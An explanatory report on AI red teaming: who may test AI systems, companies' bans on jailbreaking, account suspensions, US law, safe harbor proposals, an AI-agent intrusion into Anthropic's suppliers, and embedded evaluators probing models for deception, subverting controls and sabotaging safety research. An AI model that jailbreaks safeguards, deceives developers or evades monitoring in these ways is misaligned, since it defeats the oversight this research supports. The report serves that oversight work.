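# Who gets to red-team AI: access, legal protection and the people who do the work

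## Who tests AI systems, and what can happen to a tester nobody invited?

AI red teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its failures before someone else exploits them. A red teamer might try to make a chatbot write hate speech or leak private data, then report what worked so the developer can fix it. The name comes from the US military, which had some of its own forces play the enemy in war games (red stood for the Soviet Union). Computer security specialists later borrowed it for staged break-ins. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and finds that the boundaries of AI red teaming are still unclear. It overlaps with ordinary evaluation and with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In computer security, a red team has permission by definition, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and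 Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for outsiders who test released AI systems with or without the company's consent.

The developer's consent matters because most of the leading AI systems run on their developers' own computers. Anyone can look at a search engine or a public social media post without asking, but a chatbot usually requires an account, and only the user and the company see its answers. This gives the company unusual control over who examines the system. Several kinds of people test these systems, under very different conditions.

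| Who tests | Who lets them in | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | The employer | The employer |
| Contractors and crowdworkers | The company, directly or through a vendor | The company |
| Invited experts | The company, which selects them | The company sets the terms |
| Government institutes | The company, mostly by voluntary agreement | The institute, within that agreement |
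| Embedded assessors (outside evaluators with access inside the company) | The company, by contract | The assessor, within the contract |
| Independent testers | Nobody: they open an ordinary account or download the model | The testers, at their own risk |

Staff usually know the system best and are among the least free to talk about it. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, note that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, and that non-disclosure agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Crowdworkers need no expertise. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, once enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". For its model GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI called in more than 50 experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from policing online content. Some testing doesn't fit neatly into any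 of the rows, such as an organized event at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, where over 2,000 volunteers, including novices and even children, attacked the largest language models.

### What the contract forbids

Like other customers, independent testers start by accepting the terms of service. These terms are a contract and normally include a usage policy, which lists the uses the company permits and forbids. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include one. A tester who breaks the policy therefore breaches the contract, even if they broke no law.

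OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bans uninvited testing most bluntly. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", along with weapons development and real-money gambling. The same policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking". They define neither safety testing nor model evaluation, so a researcher has to guess which tests are allowed. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, also ban bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and a June 2025 copy of its *Services Agreement* for business customers has the same wording.

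Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to the contract tracker ConductAtlas, forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It also asks users to report harmful outputs. A user may therefore report a failure found by chance, but needs permission to jailbreak a model in search of one.

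Google's general terms prohibit jailbreaking "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", according to the July 31, 2026 copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Conduct and Abuse Policy*. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is slightly less strict because it lets Google make exceptions on scientific grounds. As of October 2025, Google also barred cloud customers from testing its services to find "limitations or vulnerabilities" unless their agreement expressly allowed it.

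The image generator Midjourney has no clause on jailbreaking in its *Terms of Service* (2026), effective May 27, but it reserves the right to ban a user "at any time, and for any reason". It also prohibits automated tools, which large-scale testing usually depends on. In its *Community Guidelines*, the company forbids even attempting to create gore or adult content, and warns that an input its filter lets through may still be prohibited.

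Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five AI providers' terms as of November 2025 and found that some were much stricter than others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban bypassing safeguards, and differ mainly in how a tester might get permission to do it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) pointed out that researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

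A company could sue a tester for breach of contract, but contract damages generally only compensate for losses, and a few hundred awkward prompts from a paying customer cost the company little. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration but keeps the right to ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. Indemnity clauses are a less obvious risk. Midjourney's users promise to cover its costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the service. In theory, a tester who showed that the generator reproduces film stills could have to pay for the film studio's claim. OpenAI asks for this promise only from businesses and organizations, which seem to include universities.

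### Losing the account

A company can close a tester's account more quickly than it can sue, and it doesn't need a court. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may do so once it determines that a user broke its rules, and it offers an appeal. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and files. Google also hears appeals. Losing access can disrupt a researcher's other work, which often depends on the same account.

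The best-documented case is that of Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films including *The Hunger Games*. In late 2023 he found that a new version of Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films from brief prompts, and he posted the results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote at the time that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his history the same day. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which the two men published in January 2024, reports that Southen opened another account, published more results and lost that account too. He opened two more to finish the project, and Midjourney banned both and kept the subscription fees.

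By their account, Midjourney also changed its terms just before Christmas. It added a sentence forbidding users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others", with legal action or a permanent ban as the penalty. That wording could easily cover an artist checking whether the generator copies films, and it is still in the terms of May 2026.

Neither account includes Midjourney's side, and the belief that it wanted to suppress the findings is inferred from the timing. The four consecutive bans are harder to dismiss. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Inflection had also suspended accounts during public-interest research, though Midjourney did it most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot tell how many suspensions there were or what the account holders had been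 doing. The case they describe is Southen's, and he co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Two American statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorization. If breaking a usage policy counted as exceeding authorization, any uninvited red teamer could be sued.

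The Supreme Court made that reading much harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. Prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by using it for a forbidden purpose. The majority instead compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a particular file or database, and that misusing information they are already allowed to see is not enough.

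That helps a tester who has a valid account and is using a chatbot the company has opened to every customer. But the Court declined to decide whether the gate must be a technical barrier or whether a contract can serve as one. The comparison to a gate also fits a chatbot's safeguards poorly, since they mostly limit what the model will produce rather than block access to files. Extracting other users' data would look more like entering a closed area, and so, probably, would returning under a new account after a ban, as Southen did. A company that sued would also have to prove a harm that the statute recognizes, usually losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

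Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) applies to people who break digital locks on copyrighted works, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) lists software among those works. An AI model is software, so the worry was that a court might treat its safeguards as a digital lock and a jailbreak as breaking it.

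The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one that would let researchers get past such measures to study bias in generative AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) records a panel in April of that year with Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, the bug-bounty firm HackerOne and a representative of copyright owners. The Office recommends an exemption only if most of the evidence supports it, and it rejected this one on October 25, 2024. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson, an official, said the Office was not judging the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". A law firm's note, OlarteMoure's *AI security research under DMCA*, adds that the Office considered the work important but concluded that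 an exemption would not solve the problems the petition raised. An exemption could not have saved Southen's accounts, for example, because it does not oblige a company to keep a customer.

The refusal did testers less harm than it might seem. *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, December 2024) reports that the Office clarified its position after repeated requests from the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research. The Office's view is that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201, so they need no exemption. A court could still read the statute differently. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

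### Material that is a crime to make

Some of what a red teamer might try to extract is illegal to possess, most clearly child sexual abuse imagery. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess such imagery, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. A tester who gets an image generator to make such pictures can therefore commit a crime, even if the aim was to expose a weakness. The company may also report the tester. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, and Anthropic reports it to the relevant authorities.

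Companies cannot waive the risk of criminal prosecution. Many violations of the CFAA are crimes, as are willful violations of section 1201 for profit. Longpre and colleagues propose a safe harbor in which companies promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers, but it would cover only civil claims, and they suggest that protection from prosecution may need a statute. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. But that policy was written about security flaws, and it is unclear whether coaxing a chatbot into hate speech counts as security research. The department can also withdraw the policy.

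### What has happened, and what people fear

Companies have closed AI testers' accounts, and Midjourney rewrote its terms within weeks of an embarrassing test. But Longpre and colleagues, writing in March 2024, named no case in which an AI company had sued a good-faith tester. Their precedents came from neighboring fields, where security researchers have faced claims under the CFAA and people studying social media have received cease-and-desist letters. In the nearest AI example, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI, trying to have the case dismissed, alleged that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

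Even when nobody sues, fear of the consequences can lead researchers to drop their work, narrow it or keep quiet about it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Longpre and colleagues found that some researchers wait for someone else to test a system first, then copy whatever that person did without being punished. Some show their findings only to close contacts, so the public and other researchers don't learn about them. Others choose safer problems, such as working on text when images would be more revealing but more likely to get them banned. They estimate that most of the research went into Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and attack without an account, and OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

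All this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, with no count of how many people dropped or changed a project. The main flaw, which the authors admit, is that they heard from researchers who had gone ahead with safety work and not from anyone who had been scared off. That could make the problem look smaller than it is. But the authors are also arguing for a remedy, which gives them a reason to overstate the problem, and their paper lists dozens of published attacks on commercial systems, so the bans did not stop this research. Researchers may also concentrate on Llama and ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to the bans. As the authors mention, they like models they can run themselves and like to test what millions of people use.

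Better evidence would have to come from the people who gave up their research. Such evidence exists for social media. The paper cites a November 2023 Ars Technica article about more than 100 researchers who said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue. Longpre and colleagues had no comparable figure for AI.

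## What did the 2024 safe harbor proposal ask for, and how much of it exists now?

In March 2024 Longpre and 22 co-authors, including Southen, asked AI companies to voluntarily promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith (a legal safe harbor) and not to close those people's accounts (a technical safe harbor). Both promises would cover tests for any output the company's usage policy prohibits, such as hate speech or dangerous advice. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these were mostly for people who find security holes.

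An open letter accompanied the paper. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), whose member Borhane Blili-Hamelin helped write both, summarizes the letter's request as "basic protections and more equitable access". More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The idea was popular with the people it would protect, but only the companies could grant that protection.

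### The two promises

A company that adopts the legal safe harbor promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may test a system and report what they find. The company gives up claims under the DMCA and treats the testing as authorized under the CFAA. For that research only, it also waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the tester, the company will make it known that the tester acted in good faith.

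In return, testers test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They may not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. A tester who comes across such data must stop, report it and delete every copy.

The condition that Longpre and colleagues call most important is that companies give up sole discretion over whether a tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors for security research in 2024, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question. A company with that power can withdraw protection from any tester whose findings it dislikes.

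The technical safe harbor is worded more softly. The company "will make all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, and it may not restrict research because it goes against the company's interests. The proposal suggests two ways to tell researchers from other users. In the first, a university or nonprofit vouches for researchers, gives them access to the model through its access keys, and answers for any misuse. Meta had already shared social media data with researchers in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. This method would achieve little if each company picked only two or three friendly institutions, so the proposal calls for the National AI Research Resource, a US government program, to help choose the institutions.

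The other way is for companies that don't want to share control over access. They would publish their criteria, answer applications within a set time and give reasons. Researchers who lost their accounts could appeal, ideally to someone outside the company.

### A suspended researcher

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice. She poses as a 15-year-old in several hundred conversations and asks how to lose weight fast. An automated filter flags her account and the company suspends it, which also stops an unrelated project she was running there. If the company hasn't promised to protect researchers from suspension or lawsuits, she has no account and could, in theory, be sued for breach of contract.

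The legal safe harbor would block the company's claim as long as she reported the bad advice and followed the rules on publishing it, but her account would stay closed.

The technical safe harbor is meant to help a suspended researcher get her account back. In the paper's most detailed sketch, she would register her project beforehand, listing her university, her access key, a timeline and the forbidden topics she planned to raise. If the filter flagged her, the company would look up the registration and check that her institution was recognized, that the conversations matched her plan and that she had not broken the disclosure rules. If it suspended her anyway, it would have to explain why to her university or supervisor, and she could appeal, with a decision in perhaps 30 days. If she had not registered, the company could simply suspend her.

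Southen would have done badly under this scheme because he is an artist with no university affiliation, and the sketch describes an appeal only for people who registered. Elsewhere, the paper recommends that anyone suspended during public-interest research should be able to appeal, which would have suited him better.

No promise from the company could remove all of the psychologist's risks. If she published chats that real teenagers had given her, their families could sue her, and the company could do little more than vouch for her good faith. It also could not protect her from prosecution if a similar test of an image generator produced sexualized pictures of teenagers.

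### Could misusers hide behind it?

The main objection is that people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer with an argument from an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute proposal for research on social media, which is that protection depends on what people did, judged afterwards, and not on who they are. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a scam and then carries out the scam has broken the rules, so the safe harbor would not protect them.

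The answer seems right for lawsuits. A promise to good-faith testers doesn't protect a fraudster, because the company can still sue him once it knows the facts. But honest testers might have to justify themselves in court, so some of their fear would remain.

Account suspensions are a harder case because companies use them to stop misuse while it is happening, and a ruling a month later cannot take back instructions the model has already given. The proposal partly concedes this. It says that an exemption from moderation may need review in advance, which is why it includes registration and recognized institutions. But then the tester's identity matters, so the reply no longer holds for the technical safe harbor.

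The paper says its proposals still need "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and more evidence on the trade-offs. Three months later, Klyman and colleagues told Congress less cautiously that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, because only some adversaries will find a flaw before somebody publishes it, which is why there is a 90-day wait.

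### When the two sides disagree

Judging conduct afterwards also requires some agreement about what happened, and in October 2026 Anthropic and Cathedral, a months-old security startup, could not agree. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' business software. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details and internal messages. It was testing under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure program, which gave it permission to test within limits. Cathedral was not testing Claude, but a dispute about testing a chatbot could easily go the same way.

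Anthropic confirmed limited access but said that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the *Washington Post*, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the program's rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that Anthropic also claimed the startup had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers'.

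Neither side is neutral, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and benefits from the publicity of a dramatic break-in, while Anthropic had an incentive to play it down. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the *Post*'s request. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

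A tester can find a serious flaw and still take more data than needed to prove it. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists, according to Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Under a sole-discretion clause like the one Anthropic had in 2024, the company would decide how many internal messages that allows. Under the safe harbor proposal, the company could not make the final decision, and a court might have to.

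### Where seven companies stood in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven companies. The table gives the position in early 2024.

| Company | Bug bounty for security flaws | Legal safe harbor | Appeal against penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security and some safety research | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None | None found |
| Anthropic | No | Security only, at its sole discretion | None found |
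| Meta | Yes | Security only, at its sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | No | No legal promise, but it allowed adversarial testing if testers reported the results | None found |
| Inflection | No | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | None | Yes |

No company had a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security, and none told users specifically why it had blocked a prompt. The proposal is inconsistent on two points: its text credits Google with a safe harbor and Anthropic with a bug bounty, but its comparison lists neither. An appeals process guarantees little, since Midjourney had one and still suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation.

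### What companies have done since

OpenAI was the first company to act. In late January 2024, after reading a draft of the unpublished paper, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This is the proposal's clearest effect on a leading company, although the word "academic" makes it unclear whether artists and journalists are covered. The authors also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy treats research, and got no reply. That policy now forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 wording.

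Other companies were slower. In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues wrote that several had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside testers. Google has since begun to hear appeals. But Google and Anthropic still require testers to get permission before jailbreaking a model, whereas the 2024 proposal would have protected anyone who followed the published rules.

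Longpre and 33 co-authors tried again in March 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals more with what happens after a tester finds a flaw. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains that many testers never report flaws because they don't know whom to tell, and that others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The group therefore designed a standard flaw report, which records the system, the time, the policy that the output violates and how to reproduce the problem. The report should also state how often the problem occurs, so that a company can tell a persistent failure from a fluke. The psychologist, for example, would report in how many of her several hundred conversations the chatbot gave dangerous advice.

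A new coordination center would pass flaw reports to everyone affected, including other developers whose models might have the same flaw. The proposal also calls for companies to accept anonymous reports and to pay bounties for safety flaws, because many existing bounties cover only security. A jailbreak that produces dieting advice would earn nothing under a security-only bounty, however harmful the advice.

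The paper supplies legal language for companies to copy, and the promise it asks them to make differs slightly from the 2024 version. The 2024 proposal covered testers who could justify their actions in court. Longpre and Appel now ask companies not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a tester broke the rules. This is better for testers because they would no longer have to prove their innocence.

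Some of this became available in January 2026, when HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched its *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* and cited the 2025 paper in its documentation. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support testers if third parties sue them. Under HackerOne's guidelines, a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether a tester acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides cannot agree, they should look to best practices and standards. This would not necessarily have ended Cathedral's argument with Anthropic, because Cathedral said it had followed best practice.

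HackerOne switches on its older safe harbor for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI framework. Adopting the framework doesn't change the scope of a company's program, so testers of a chatbot gain nothing if the program doesn't list it. The framework also covers only systems the company owns or controls. If the psychologist had tested a diet app built on OpenAI's model, the app's maker could not have promised anything on OpenAI's behalf. The announcement also leaves out most of the technical safe harbor, because it contains no promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals.

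HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the AI safe harbor. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted the safe harbor. Johnson wrote at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally controlled outside research more tightly. In the disclosure policy he quotes, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they discover but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

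### What governments have done

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting good-faith security research is the closest thing American testers have to official protection. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, told Johnson in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department isn't hostile to protecting such research, since its computer-crime section supported the copyright exemption that the Copyright Office refused in 2024.

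Klyman and colleagues had asked Congress to go further by expanding a Defense Department bug bounty for AI to cover unsafe behavior as well as security flaws, and by adding AI platforms to a proposed safe harbor for social media research.

American states have focused on regulating developers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe harbors for hackers, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of them are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Among other things, they require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. None of the ten bills makes researchers liable for anything, but none has a safe harbor for researchers who use an AI model to test other systems. The laws also offer little to people who test the model itself. California's, for example, protects certain employees who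 report dangers, but not outsiders who look for them.

Disclose.io worries that the laws could make research harder, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the target. The project presents this as an inference and notes that AI companies refused such requests before the laws existed. It prefers Connecticut's version, which defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and so excludes authorized tests. This definition helps uninvited testers less, because they lack authorization.

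The European Union has come closer to the 2024 proposal. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or findings. The evaluators have to respect users' data and follow the company's disclosure procedure, and the company may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These commitments amount to both of the safe harbors in the proposal, but apparently only for evaluators to whom the company has given access.

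Companies cannot exempt testers from criminal law, but the British government has proposed doing so for some of them. Its plan, announced in November 2025, would let it authorize AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery. The plan would protect only testers approved in advance, so an artist or a student who ran the same test without approval could still face prosecution.

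## How do companies choose outside testers, and does it matter who they are?

A safe harbor would protect testers whom no company had chosen. For now, developers pick the outsiders who get the most access to their systems, and decide how much those testers see and what they may publish.

Researcher access programs offer outside testers the least. OpenAI and Anthropic let researchers apply for free credit to run experiments on their models, and OpenAI's program has offered up to $1,000. Successful applicants mostly get the same things as paying customers, at a lower price.

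OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, which opened in September 2023, recruits individuals to test models, often before release. OpenAI invited applications from specialists in fields including chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. It said it would select for expertise, a mix of countries and languages, and a lack of conflicts of interest. It chooses members for particular projects and pays them for their work, which sometimes takes only a few hours a year. Many projects require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. An artist like Southen might have been a strong candidate, but under such an agreement he could not have posted his film frames online.

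Companies also invite whole organizations. OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test GPT-5 for skills such as deception and hacking, and let them use their own methods. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

Longpre and colleagues argued that access programs are a poor substitute for independent research because they represent too little of the research community, lack funding and are not independent of the companies' interests.

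### Assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside organizations often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, points out that a model can do damage while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model, which outsiders can't judge by testing only the model.

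In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know. The six have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), details the terms, which are the most generous of three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve whatever they publish.

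OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
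- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Near-employee access, except to customer data, legal advice and usually model architecture | An agreed topic for each; OpenAI rules on Transluce's requests for more access |
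| Money | Under discussion; METR may fund part of the work itself | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can remove information in set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can seek redactions of confidential material and ask for delays |
| Veto over the report | No | No general veto, but Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

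OpenAI's assessors have some protection against censorship. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

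Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. He seems to be right. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them, even if the public does not.

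### What readers of the public version miss

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much can depend on what a company withholds. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The older terms of their engagement let Anthropic veto or redact the review, but it did neither.

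The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Unlike the public version, the internal version contained examples of worrying behavior and of how the company's monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 reports that those examples persuaded the reviewers that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers also raised their estimate of the risk that a model could sabotage safety research in two particular ways. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld.

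Two weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with heavy redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. For this study it could redact anything not already public, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, which covered only set categories.

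According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, the company put the speed-up at just under a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

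Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on private judgments like these at all. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is young and that nobody can develop safety standards from opinions when the grounds for them are hidden. METR's November study supports her worry. METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and other experts might have read it differently.

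A more modest remedy is to tell readers what conditions the evaluators worked under. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and openness about both. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI, and will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers could then judge how far to trust the report, though they still wouldn't know what was in the missing evidence.

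### Should the company choose?

Companies have good reasons to limit who gets access. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. METR, one of Anthropic's outside testers, also works with its competitors, so a careless remark could reveal a trade secret. Anthropic therefore keeps model architecture out of most discussions and separates the six assessors from the rest of METR.

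Staff time is another limit, because no company could support a detailed review by everyone who applied. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

These are reasons to keep the group small and careful, but they don't explain why the company should choose its members. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) emphasizes this difference and argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no power that Anthropic could not take back. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it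 shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Assessors who want to be invited back may go easy on the company, though METR's record so far suggests otherwise. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the evidence was inadequate for the report's conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. But this is only one evaluator and one company, and the public would not see this kind of disagreement if a company invited only lenient evaluators.

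Money creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run. It has promised a proposal on government support by December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The conflict could have been larger at OpenAI, which considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz.

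Application schemes have a less visible bias, because the applicants select themselves. The only people who apply to OpenAI's Red Teaming Network are those who know about it, have the time and can accept secrecy. A journalist who intends to publish, or someone who distrusts OpenAI, has little reason to apply.

### Do different people find different flaws?

OpenAI asked for a mix of countries and languages because it expected different people to notice different problems. This is plausible, since a psychologist testing a chatbot's dieting advice would recognize a dangerous calorie target that most engineers would miss. But expertise, language and demographic background are separate traits, and the evidence that each one matters is different.

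The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was the first large attempt to open red teaming to the public. According to its organizers' transparency report, 2,244 participants had 50 minutes each and held 17,469 conversations with eight language models. They attempted 21 challenges, from extracting hidden information to producing political misinformation, and about 15% of the conversations succeeded. The organizers brought in community college students and other people who rarely attend hacking conferences. The results showed that novices can find many flaws, but not that a varied crowd finds more than a uniform one, because the exercise had no uniform crowd for comparison.

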